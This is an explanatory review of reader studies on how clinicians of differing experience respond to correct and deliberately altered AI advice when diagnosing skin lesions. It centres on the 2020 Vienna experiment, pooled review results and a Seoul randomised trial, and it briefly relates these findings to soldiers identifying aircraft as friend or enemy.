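# Clinician experience and misleading AI advice in skin cancer diagnosis, and what the studies suggest about soldiers and wrong target identifications

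## How studies of skin lesion diagnosis test advice from a machine

In a reader study, several people judge the same kind of images under set conditions, and researchers score their answers against a known correct one. Dermatology researchers use these studies to find out what happens when a clinician diagnosing a skin lesion (any spot, patch or growth that differs from the skin around it) also sees a diagnosis from a computer program. The program's advice can correct a clinician's mistake or, if the advice is wrong, cause one. Much of the research is about whether experience changes that balance, and in particular whether it protects clinicians from wrong advice. Military researchers have begun to ask the same question about people whose equipment labels targets for them.

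### Diagnosing by eye

Melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, is the skin cancer most likely to kill, and in its early stages it can look like an ordinary mole. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, describe its diagnosis as a balance between missing an early melanoma and cutting out too many harmless moles. Clinicians decide whether to remove a mole mainly by looking at it. Many use a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens that reduces reflection from the skin's surface and reveals colours and structures in the upper layers that the naked eye cannot see. The examination is called dermoscopy, and a photograph taken through the lens is called a dermoscopic image.

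Reading a dermoscopic image takes training. Clinicians learn to name its features (a network of pigment, globules, streaks, dots, vessels, white or blue-grey areas) and then either recognise the overall pattern or score the features against a checklist. No single feature is decisive in every case, and the rules change with the part of the body. On the palms and soles, pigment that runs along the ridges of the skin points to melanoma, while pigment in the furrows more often belongs to a harmless mole. According to *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), novices commonly do no better with dermoscopy than with the naked eye until they have had formal training.

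The accepted standard for scoring a diagnosis is histopathology, in which a doctor removes all or part of the lesion and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. This standard is good but imperfect. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight expert pathologists to review 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue. Some of the advice that a reader study counts as wrong may therefore concern lesions on which expert pathologists would disagree.

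Doctors have little reason to cut out a lesion that looks harmless, so many images in these studies have no tissue result. In *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) reviewed twelve studies of clinicians working with AI. Only two had tissue results for every image. The others accepted substitutes for some lesions, such as agreement among several experts or more than eighteen months of photographs showing no change.

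Researchers usually report accuracy as two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a person recognises as cancer, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions they recognise as harmless. *Skin cancer excisions and histopathology outcomes when following a contemporary population‐based cohort* reports on 138 lesions that doctors removed or sampled, of which 45 were cancers. Clinicians had suspected 37 of the 45 beforehand, a sensitivity of 82%. They had judged 69 of the 93 harmless lesions to be harmless, a specificity of 74%.

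Overall accuracy can be misleading. If ten lesions in a hundred are melanomas, a person who answers "harmless" every time is right in 90% of cases and misses every cancer. Sensitivity and specificity also show how errors differ with training. Pham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 100 studies, in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 85.7% for melanoma and a specificity of 81.3%. Inexperienced dermatologists reached 78.0% and 69.5%. Primary care physicians reached 49.5% and 91.3%, so they missed about half the melanomas but seldom raised a false alarm. Wrong advice can lower sensitivity when it calls a melanoma harmless, and specificity when it calls a harmless lesion cancer.

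### What the program produces

An image classifier takes a digital image and gives a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list, for instance 70% melanoma, 25% mole and 5% for everything else. Most of the classifiers in these studies are neural networks. Developers train them on images with known diagnoses, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. The training collections in the studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed ranged from 872 images, for a program that dealt only with melanoma of the palms and soles, to more than 200,000.

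The clinician may see the whole list of probabilities, the top three diagnoses, or a single score for the chance of cancer. Classifiers of this kind are accurate enough to give useful advice. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of eleven prospective studies, which followed patients forward in time rather than using old image collections. AI systems and dermatologists performed about equally well on melanoma in these studies.

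### The steps of a reader study

An experiment by Cho and colleagues in South Korea, one of the twelve in the review by Krakowski and colleagues, follows the basic design of these studies. The 44 participants were 6 dermatologists, 12 doctors training in dermatology, 9 specialists from other fields and 17 medical students. Each made a first judgement without help, rating 40 photographs of lip lesions, half of them malignant, as benign or malignant. They then saw the advice, which was the program's estimate of the probability of cancer, and rated the lesions again as their final judgement. The researchers scored both sets of ratings against the diagnoses on record and took the difference between the two scores as the effect of the advice.

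In nine of the twelve studies, the same person judged each case first without AI and then with it. This design compares each participant with themselves, so differences in skill between people do not distort the result. However, the final judgement comes after a second look, which might change some answers even without advice. Some researchers left a gap of two weeks or two months between the two rounds, and others gave participants help on only half the cases.

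Researchers must also decide whether to ask for a first judgement before showing the machine's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice in many fields. Of these, 20 used this two-step form and 4 showed the advice together with the case (some did both). Showing everything at once may be closer to how software works in a busy clinic, but researchers then can't tell whether a person who gave the machine's answer was following the machine or had reached that answer alone. Committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it, so two-step experiments could understate how far a machine sways someone who sees its label from the start.

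### Natural errors and altered predictions

Researchers can study wrong advice by showing participants a program's real output for every image, then separately analyzing the images the program got wrong. This design gives a fair estimate of the program's overall effect, both helpful and harmful, for those participants and images. It gives weaker evidence about the effect of wrong advice, because an accurate program makes few errors and the estimate may rest on a handful of lesions. Those lesions are also unlikely to be typical. If a melanoma looks odd enough for the program to misclassify it, many clinicians would probably have struggled with it unaided.

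Experimenters can instead create errors on purpose by changing a correct output into an incorrect one, called an altered prediction. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed dermatologists 24 lesions and gave wrong suggestions on 5 of them, picked at random. Because the choice was random, bad advice was no more likely to fall on hard lesions than on easy ones, so a drop in accuracy on those 5 is much better evidence that the advice caused it. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, used altered predictions for their much-cited finding that faulty AI can mislead clinicians of every level, including experts.

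Studies that alter a program's predictions cannot show how often a real program would mislead people, because the experimenters set the error rate. They may also put an error on an easy lesion that no working classifier would get wrong, and a clinician may spot that error more easily than one that a real program would make.

Some researchers use a program's real errors but show them more often than they would normally occur. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 86% accuracy, then selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants therefore saw errors more than three times as often as they would have in ordinary use.

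### When person and machine disagree

Suppose a clinician has to decide whether a dark spot on a patient's back is melanoma or harmless, and tissue examination later shows that it was melanoma. If the clinician's first judgement differs from the machine's advice, exactly one of them is right, and the clinician can keep that judgement or switch to the machine's answer. Schemmer and colleagues named the four possible outcomes.

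| First judgement | Machine's advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (wrong) | Melanoma (right) | Melanoma (right) | Correct AI reliance |
| Harmless (wrong) | Melanoma (right) | Harmless (wrong) | Under-reliance |
| Melanoma (right) | Harmless (wrong) | Melanoma (right) | Correct self-reliance |
| Melanoma (right) | Harmless (wrong) | Harmless (wrong) | Over-reliance |

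Over many lesions, the counts yield two ratios:

- relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)
- relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Relative AI reliance is the percentage of cases in which a person switches to the machine's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the machine's is right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage of cases in which they keep their first answer when it was right and the machine's is wrong. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who always follows the machine scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

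The hotel-review experiment shows how the ratios affect accuracy. Participants who saw the machine's advice without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. They rejected most of the bad advice, but their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% because they also rejected most of the good advice and half of all the advice was bad. With a more accurate machine, the same habits would have raised their accuracy. The machine's break-even accuracy is the level at which the gains and losses cancel.

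Automation bias, shown in the table as over-reliance, means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion, shown as under-reliance, means rejecting machine advice that would have improved the decision. Raees and Papangelis trace over-reliance to complacency or a belief that the system is superior, and under-reliance to people's confidence in their own ability or a low opinion of the machine. A single case proves neither, because a clinician who is right 70% of the time and has a program that is right 95% of the time would do better to defer in most disagreements, and will sometimes defer to an error.

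Both ratios leave out every case in which the person and the machine agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether a person who kept an answer relied on the machine or on their own judgment. This is sensible, but it affects comparisons between beginners and experts. If a beginner mistakes a melanoma for a mole and the machine gives the same wrong answer, neither ratio counts the case, even though the false reassurance may harm the patient. Beginners' first answers are also right less often, and presumably on easier lesions, so their relative self-reliance is measured on a different set of cases from an expert's.

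Papers also differ in their terminology. Raees and Papangelis found three naming schemes. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the machine's correct one, the outcome is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

### Measuring experience

Researchers sort participants by profession, by years of practice or by test score, and a person can rank high on one measure and low on another. Krakowski and colleagues grouped clinicians by profession into dermatologists, residents (doctors still in specialist training) and everyone else. The last group included both medical students and family doctors, some of whom may have practised for decades but examined few dermoscopic images.

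Years of experience are a more precise measure, though researchers group them differently. Küper and colleagues divided dermatologists at five years. According to ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026), Anriot and colleagues used bands of under three years, three to ten years, and over ten years. Physicians in the top band chose correctly among nine categories of lesion 74.2% of the time, compared with an average of 65.9% for all the physicians, according to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). But years of experience don't measure how much a clinician practises. The eight pathologists in the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues had between 13 and 40 years of experience, and their monthly caseloads ranged from 400 to 7,000 lesions.

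A clinician's score on images diagnosed without AI advice measures skill at the task itself, but it is noisy. On a test of 24 images, a single answer moves the score by about four percentage points. Correct advice can also help low scorers more simply because they have more mistakes to correct, whatever their attitude to the machine. A finding that experience protects against wrong advice may hold for one measure of experience and fail for another. Research on AI advice outside medicine offers little help with this question because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or online workers.

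### The same sequence with a military target

An operator who looks at an aircraft or vehicle and then sees a machine's label for it goes through the same steps as the clinician. Both form a first impression, receive advice that may be wrong, and decide whether to change their answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this with cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy for future officers. Each cadet identified an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail, received a recommendation, and could then keep or revise the answer. The researchers counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion, so their results can be compared with those from dermatology. They note that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is scarce. Dermatology studies have tested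 people at every stage of training, so they may suggest how experience could help a soldier.

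## The 2020 Vienna study: 302 clinicians, good predictions and altered ones

Two claims recur in later research on clinicians and skin cancer software: the least experienced clinicians gain most from good advice, and bad advice misleads clinicians at every level. Both come from a single article by Tschandl and colleagues, but the first has more evidence behind it. The experiment on good advice had 302 participants and ran for more than seven months, while the one on bad advice had 155 and ran for about five weeks. In a blog post about the work, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler explain that they first planned only to compare ways of presenting advice. They added "rogue" AI and several clinical scenarios with help from the journal's reviewers and editor.

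### The classifier and its seven diagnoses

Tschandl and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, the type of program then used for most image recognition. The 34-layer network had already learned to sort everyday photographs, and they trained it further on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions. For each new image, the network gave seven probabilities that added up to 100%.

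Three of the seven diagnoses count as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and usually slow-growing skin cancer), and a joint category for actinic keratoses (sun-damaged patches that can become cancer) and intraepithelial carcinomas (cancers still confined to the top layer of skin). The four harmless diagnoses are moles, benign keratinocytic lesions (mostly waxy growths and age spots), dermatofibromas (small firm nodules) and vascular lesions (overgrown blood vessels). Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), who ran *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* on the same website, report that more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen in practice fall into one of these seven groups.

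On a separate test set of 1,511 images, the network's diagnosis was correct 80.3% of the time. More than half of those images showed ordinary moles, so Tschandl and colleagues also calculated its accuracy for each of the seven diagnoses and averaged the results, which gave 77.7%. This lower figure is the fairer comparison with the clinicians' scores, because the clinicians saw equal numbers of each diagnosis.

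About half of the test images (786) had a diagnosis from a tissue sample. For another 458, photographs taken over more than eighteen months showed no change, and for most of the rest the researchers relied on agreement among experts. They left out lesions with ambiguous pathology reports. Leaving them out makes it less likely that a "wrong" answer in the study was a matter of opinion, but it also means clinicians weren't tested on some of the lesions they find hardest.

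### Four ways of giving advice

Tschandl and colleagues recruited raters through the mailing lists and social media of the International Society of Dermoscopy. The 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They reported their experience with dermoscopy, then took short screening tests, such as separating melanomas from other lesions, so the researchers could check whether the reported experience was plausible.

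The raters worked through batches of 28 images, four for each diagnosis. They chose one of the seven diagnoses, saw one form of advice, and chose again. The advice took four forms:

- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single number, the network's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the network had picked from its training collection
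- the percentage of human raters who had chosen each diagnosis, from a pool of 511 people in an earlier study

Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when clinicians saw the network's seven probabilities, a gain of 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2). The percentages from the human crowd also raised accuracy, but the malignancy score and the similar images did not.

The malignancy score's failure isn't surprising, since a probability of cancer doesn't help a clinician tell one harmless lesion from another, such as a mole from a dermatofibroma. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the score may still be useful for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds for the seven probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images as the test went on. The researchers tried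 only one version of this approach and accept that another might do better.

These two failures also make it unlikely that raters improved just because they looked at the image again. They got a second look with every form of advice, but did not measurably improve with two of the four. The 13-point gain therefore very probably came from the content of the advice.

Raters also took account of the probabilities the network gave. When they changed their answer, they nearly always switched to the network's top-ranked diagnosis, and they did so more often when its probability was much higher than that of their own choice. They tended to keep an answer that the network ranked second or third. When shown the malignancy score, they switched between a harmless and a malignant diagnosis at an average probability below 25%, rather than the 50% that would treat both mistakes as equally bad. Nobody had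 told them to do this or told them how accurate the network was. The lower threshold was sensible because a missed cancer usually harms a patient more than an unnecessary biopsy.

Tschandl and colleagues also state that good support makes diagnosis more accurate than either physicians or AI alone. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary on dermoscopy, cites the study as showing that clinicians working with AI outperformed AI alone. This doesn't hold for individual clinicians, who reached 77.0% accuracy with the network's help, while the network alone reached 77.7%.

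People and the network together did better than the network alone only when the people were in groups. The researchers simulated panels of three to five raters, using 600 images that several people had rated, and took each panel's most popular answer. Single raters were right 64.8% of the time on these images, panels 73.7% and the network 76.9%. Averaging the panel's votes with the network's probabilities gave 81.0%. In a later study with a stronger program, individuals with advice again did no better than the program alone. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, gave 41 clinicians the same kind of advice on the same test images. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, while the program alone scored 81%.

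### Experience and gain

Tschandl and colleagues sorted raters into five groups by their experience with dermoscopy. The table shows the number of people in each group in the main experiment and in the later one with altered predictions.

| Experience with dermoscopy | Main experiment | Later experiment, regular predictions | Later experiment, altered predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 49 | 65 | 63 |
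| More than 1 year, occasional use | 45 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 to 5 years, regular use | 110 | 29 | 29 |
| More than 5 years, regular use | 83 | 17 | 17 |
| More than 10 years | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 302 | 155 | 152 |

The experts in the bottom row were the raters with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience. There were only 15 of them across all professions, although 169 of the 302 raters were qualified dermatologists.

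Less experienced raters gained more from the seven probabilities, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between experience and gain was −0.18, where 0 would mean no link and −1 a perfect negative one. The confidence interval runs from −0.28 to −0.07, so the link is probably real. But experience accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gain (the square of the correlation), so a rater's years of experience are a poor guide to how much that rater would benefit.

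The true link may be somewhat stronger than that, because the study measured each person's gain crudely. The raters judged 13,428 images, or about 44 each, spread over four forms of advice, so a typical person's gain from the network's probabilities rests on about eleven images. One lucky or unlucky answer changes that gain by nine percentage points, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The groups were also fairly close in skill to begin with. When Rinner and colleagues scored people on the same website without any advice, those with more than ten years of experience were right 68.4% of the time and everyone else 58.6%.

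Experience had a clearer effect on how often people changed their minds. Tschandl and colleagues found that the least experienced raters changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the network's probabilities, while experts changed 14.7%. Part of this gap comes from skill, since experts are right more often and so disagree less with a good program. Other studies have also found a larger effect among less experienced clinicians. Yan and colleagues found gains of 17, 12 and 6 percentage points for clinicians of low, medium and high competence, and Krakowski and colleagues have pooled gains by profession across several studies.

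The gain also varied by disease and was largest for actinic keratoses and intraepithelial carcinomas, at 31.5 points. Tschandl and colleagues investigated why the network did so well on these and found that it gave unusual weight to the skin around the lesion. Actinic keratoses grow on skin with long-term sun damage, and the researchers suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and miss the damage beside it. They gave 189 medical students a half-hour introduction to dermoscopy, tested them on 25 images, told them about this clue and then repeated the same test. The share of actinic keratoses that the students identified rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and their accuracy over all diagnoses rose from 55.2% to 59.1%, though a little of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, at least some of the network's benefit came from a clue that can be taught in a few minutes, and someone who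 has learned it is also better placed to notice when the network gets such a lesion wrong.

### Confidence, measured by speed

Tschandl and colleagues wanted to know whether a rater's confidence mattered as well as experience. They inferred confidence from response time rather than asking raters how confident they felt. They counted an answer as confident if the rater gave it faster than their own average, and as not confident if slower.

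On this measure, raters overall changed 14.7% of their confident answers and 37.5% of the others. Experts who were not confident gained 13.4 points from the network's advice, about as much as the average rater gained overall. Confident experts gained nothing (−0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −6.8 to 5.4). When the network's first choice contradicted them, experts switched in 53.9% of cases when they had answered slowly and in 29.8% when they had answered quickly. The least experienced raters tended to accept the network's diagnosis over their own even when they had answered quickly.

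Speed is a reasonable but rough stand-in for confidence. A quick answer may only mean that the image was easy. The method also classes some of practically every rater's answers as confident and others as unconfident, even if the rater felt sure of all of them or none. Still, quick answers were more accurate in the study by Rinner and colleagues. Experts' quick answers were right 74.1% of the time and their slow ones 55.6%. The gap was smaller for non-experts, at 61.4% against 51.9%.

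### Altering the predictions

A classifier can make serious errors when it is given images unlike those it learned from or, less probably, when somebody tampers with an image to fool it. Tschandl and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same website to see how such errors would affect clinicians. This time they showed only the seven probabilities.

Each round contained one image per diagnosis shown with the network's real output, two images shown with altered output, and eight photographs that patients had taken themselves. To alter a prediction, the researchers took an image that the network had diagnosed correctly and switched the probabilities so that a random incorrect diagnosis ranked first. For instance, a lesion that the network had rated as 80% melanoma might have been shown to the rater as 80% dermatofibroma. Raters again answered before and after seeing the probabilities.

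The median rater's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points between the first and final judgement with regular predictions, and fell by 6.3 points with altered ones. Both changes were far too consistent across raters to be chance. Each rater's final answers were compared with their own first answers on the same images, so the fall is hard to explain by anything other than the advice.

If every rater had followed every altered prediction, accuracy on those images would have dropped to zero. Unaided raters were right about 64% of the time in the main experiment. If the same was true here, the 6.3-point loss means that the median rater gave up roughly one right answer in ten, so relative self-reliance was high.

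If an unaltered prediction adds 9.5 points and an altered one subtracts 6.3, gains and losses cancel when about 60% of predictions are altered. Since the network was itself wrong on some of the unaltered images, its overall accuracy at that break-even point would be a little over 30%. This estimate is crude, because medians don't combine so neatly and raters who saw that many absurd suggestions would presumably start ignoring them. But it suggests that a program that was wrong a fifth of the time would have done little harm to these clinicians' results on average, though it would have endangered the patients whose lesions it got wrong.

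Some of the regular predictions were also wrong. The network's accuracy averaged 77.7% per diagnosis, so it would have misclassified one or two of the seven regular images in a typical round. The 9.5-point gain already includes any harm from those mistakes. Tschandl and colleagues give no separate result for them, so their article has no direct measurement of how the network's own errors affected diagnoses.

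### How well the result holds for experts

The evidence that altered predictions mislead clinicians in general is good. For experts it is thin.

Only 14 of the raters had more than ten years of experience. Each round had two altered images, so these 14 people would make 28 judgements of altered images if each played one round. The methods section does not include the number of rounds each person completed. Some must have played more than once, because a person who sees only two altered images can change by 0, 50 or 100 points, and the median could not be −6.3 if everyone had played a single round. Even so, the experts' result probably rests on a few dozen judgements, or perhaps one or two hundred. Küper and colleagues later gave every dermatologist five wrong suggestions, so the number per person is known in that study.

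The published significance test also pools raters of all experience levels. Those with less than a year of experience outnumbered the experts by more than four to one, so novices could have produced a clear overall effect almost by themselves. A chart in the article shows the spread of results for each experience group, but the text gives no average, confidence interval or test for the 14 experts alone. It is reasonable to conclude that experts can be misled too, but the group is too small to show whether they are misled as easily as beginners or less easily.

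It also matters that participants volunteered online for something presented as a game. Rinner and colleagues describe leaderboards on the website and, in their own study there, a limit of 25 seconds per image, with experts taking under four seconds on average. A specialist with a patient in the room can take more time, ask how long the mole has been there, and compare it with the patient's other moles. Someone who bears no responsibility for a lesion, and will never learn what happened to it, may accept a suggestion with less thought. But people who join an international dermoscopy society's mailing list and volunteer to diagnose moles in a game are probably better at it than most of their colleagues.

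Random errors may also not resemble the ones a real program makes, and in some respects they should be easier to spot. A classifier that misreads a melanoma will usually label it a mole, which looks similar. The random procedure was as likely to label it a vascular lesion, which an experienced clinician should reject at once.

Other features of the method have the opposite effect. Raters followed the network more readily when it gave one diagnosis a high probability, and classifiers tend to assign higher probabilities when they are right. The researchers started from correct predictions, so if the false diagnosis kept the original probability, it would have looked more certain than most mistakes that classifiers make on their own.

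The images would also have been easier than the ones a program gets wrong on its own. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five different networks on a large public collection and found 823 images that all five misclassified. They showed 190 of these, mixed with 80 images that all five had got right, to six dermatologists with more than twenty years of experience each. The dermatologists, who saw no machine advice, were right 66.2% of the time on the images the networks had got right and 29.6% of the time on the images the networks had misclassified.

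Those 190 images are an extreme selection, since most images misclassified by one network would not also be misclassified by four others. But they show why altered predictions and natural errors can do different amounts of damage. A clinician who is right only 30% of the time has few correct diagnoses for bad advice to overturn, whereas altered predictions fall on lesions that the clinician would more often have diagnosed correctly. The Vienna method may therefore overstate how many correct diagnoses each error by a real program would spoil. It also can't capture the false reassurance when a clinician and a program naturally make the same mistake.

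The loss of 6.3 points refers to exact diagnoses, and a wrong diagnosis is not always dangerous. If the lesion is a basal cell carcinoma, two of the six possible wrong answers are also malignant, and a doctor who accepted either would still treat it as a cancer. If the lesion is a mole, three of the six wrong answers are other harmless growths. Tschandl and colleagues do not report how many cancers raters called harmless because of the altered predictions, which is the figure that would matter most to a patient.

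### Patients' photographs and second opinions

The remaining eight images in each round came from an Australian trial in which people at high risk of skin cancer photographed their own lesions through a dermoscopic lens. They show how a classifier can perform outside the conditions it was trained for, because some were of low quality or showed types of lesion that the network had never seen. Tschandl and colleagues found that the network correctly diagnosed 53.9% of these low-quality or unfamiliar images, compared with 76.2% of the other photographs in the collection. A faulty program in real use would probably behave more like this than like one with every answer reversed.

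For the test with human raters, the researchers kept only pigmented lesions and dropped the poor images. The network's advice raised the 64 raters with less than a year of experience to about the level of the 14 experts. This is the study's most encouraging result for beginners, but an average over 14 experts is imprecise, so "about the level" covers a fairly wide range. The photographs also included no melanomas and few other cancers, so the result is little evidence about whether a beginner with a program could safely replace an expert in the cases where expertise matters most.

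Tschandl and colleagues also tested the network as a filter for deciding which patients in the same trial needed to see a specialist. They flagged a patient if any photograph had a malignancy probability of 17% or more, a threshold they took from the behaviour of the raters in the main experiment. This caught 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer and cleared 59.2% of those without. The filter caught only 58.7% of the malignant photographs when each was assessed separately, so much of its success came from patients having sent several pictures.

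A smaller experiment came closer to ordinary practice. Eight dermatologists and three residents reviewed lesions they had diagnosed in person some months earlier, without being told that the patients had been theirs. When they saw the network's probabilities, their share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. In 7 of 45 decisions about harmless lesions, they switched from cutting the lesion out to monitoring it, and they did not make more such switches for malignant ones. The doctors had been responsible for these patients, but only eleven took part, they were reconsidering decisions already made, and nobody altered the advice.

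### Should confident experts ignore the machine?

Tschandl and colleagues concluded from the results on answering speed that experts who feel highly confident of a diagnosis should ignore the machine or not use it at all, because they are usually right and gain nothing from it. Following this recommendation would also protect those experts from wrong advice.

The evidence for it is slight. It comes from 15 people, and the confidence interval for their gain runs from a loss of nearly seven points to a benefit of five. Even a net gain of zero would not mean the advice had no effect. Confident experts switched to the network's answer in about three in ten disagreements, so if their net gain was zero, the advice must have corrected some mistakes and caused others. An expert who ignored the advice would avoid the mistakes it causes but still make the ones it would have corrected.

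Those old mistakes are not rare. In Rinner and colleagues' data, experts' quick answers had a sensitivity of 79.4% for malignant lesions, so they mislabelled about one malignant lesion in five as harmless. A warning would help most in these cases, but under the rule the expert would never see it. The Vienna researchers counted every wrong diagnosis equally. If they had given more weight to missed cancers, their advice to confident experts might have been different. A more cautious rule would let experts disregard the machine when it classifies a suspicious lesion as harmless, but would have them look again when it classifies a harmless-looking lesion as cancer.

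The rule also depends on how good the machine is. Yan and colleagues tested a program trained on more than two million images, and the nine most competent clinicians improved by 6 points when using it. The researchers did not separate quick answers from slow ones, so all of that gain may have come from cases where the clinicians were unsure, as it did in Vienna. But the more a program outperforms an expert, the more often it will be right when the two disagree, and the more a confident expert loses by not looking at its advice.

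## Which clinicians gain most: pooled results and studies with patients

Later research supports the Vienna finding that beginners gain most from good advice, and the evidence now includes a randomised trial with patients. But their extra gain varies widely between studies, and some of it exists only because beginners have more mistakes to correct.

### Ten studies pooled

Krakowski and colleagues could extract usable figures from ten of the twelve studies they reviewed. In those ten, clinicians' pooled sensitivity rose from 74.8% without AI to 81.1% with it, and their pooled specificity rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. They also calculated separate results for three groups of clinicians. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their figures, give the share of each group's errors that disappeared with AI.

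| Group | Studies | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI | Fall in missed cancers | Fall in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8%, 86.5% | 79.2%, 87.2% | 26% | 38% |
| Residents | 6 | 77.8%, 85.4% | 80.1%, 87.6% | 34% | 38% |
| Other medical professionals | 4 | 66.3%, 79.3% | 70.1%, 80.9% | 39% | 36% |

The "other medical professionals" were general practitioners, specialists from other fields, nurse practitioners and medical students. They gained 13 points in sensitivity and 11 in specificity, while dermatologists gained 5 and 8. However, all three groups cut their false alarms by a little over a third. The non-dermatologists gained more in specificity because they started with more false alarms. They also cut their missed cancers by a larger proportion than dermatologists did, so the advice may have helped them more in detecting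 cancers.

It is less certain that the groups gained by different amounts than that each group gained. Krakowski and colleagues tested whether each of the three groups did better with AI than without it, and all three did. But their published tests don't compare one group's gain with another's, and the figures for non-dermatologists are imprecise. Without AI, non-dermatologists' sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 75%.

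The groups also come from partly different experiments. Three of the pooled studies included only dermatologists. Another included only primary care physicians and nurse practitioners, who worked from ordinary photographs of a much wider range of skin conditions. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from differences in the lesions or the programs. Krakowski and colleagues advise caution about the subgroup results.

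Non-dermatologists with AI performed about as well as dermatologists without it (79.3% and 80.9%, compared with 81.8% and 79.2%). Krakowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but four studies are too few to show that the groups are equivalent.

In their review, Krakowski and colleagues say little about wrong advice. They note that in two of the studies, the Vienna experiment and a trial in Seoul, clinicians did worse when the program was wrong. They did not pool those results or divide them by experience. Their averages show what clinicians gained from the mix of right and wrong advice these particular programs gave.

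### A randomised trial in Seoul

Only three of the ten pooled studies took place in a clinic. The strongest of these is the Seoul trial, which Kim, Moon and colleagues (2022) reported in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Krakowski and colleagues cite it as Han et al.). Its 576 patients had come to a large hospital with a lesion that they or a doctor suspected was skin cancer. Four interns, in their first year after qualifying, and four first-year dermatology residents examined them.

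Kim's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, describes the procedure in more detail. The trainee took the patient's history, examined the lesion without a dermatoscope, photographed it and wrote down up to three diagnoses. Patients were randomly assigned to be diagnosed with or without the program's help. For the 295 patients in the AI group, the trainee uploaded the photographs, saw the program's five most probable diagnoses and a malignancy score, and could then revise the list. Tissue samples confirmed the correct diagnosis for 524 of the 576 patients.

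The trainees' leading diagnosis was right for 53.9% of patients with AI and 43.8% without it. Nearly all the difference came from the interns, who were right 54.7% of the time with AI and 30.7% without. The residents did not gain significantly.

The thesis suggests why, although its figures differ slightly from the published ones. On its own, the program was right for 49.2% of the patients in the AI group. Before seeing its advice, the interns were right for 30.0% of their patients and the residents for 50.3%. Afterwards the interns reached 53.3% and the residents 51.7%, a net improvement for the residents of two patients out of 145. The residents were already about as accurate as the program before they saw its advice. First-year residents are hardly experts, but in this trial their training was enough to leave them almost no benefit from a program of modest accuracy.

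The sample was only eight doctors, and Kim reports that their individual changes ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 41. The trainees showed no improvement during their first ten cases with the program, but gained up to 22 points in later cases. They may have needed time to learn how to use the tool, so short reader studies could understate what beginners gain. With AI, the interns also recognised more of the cancers as possible cancers (80.0% against 56.3%), but the trial included too few cancers to rule out chance, with only eight melanomas in total.

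The program's errors also did harm, lowering the trainees' accuracy by 12.2% when all three of its leading diagnoses were wrong. According to the thesis, all three were wrong for about 27% of the AI group, or roughly 80 patients. If the 12.2% is in percentage points, the trainees lost a net total of about ten correct diagnoses. Some of the program's errors were unavoidable because it had not been trained to identify 30 of the 83 conditions in the trial.

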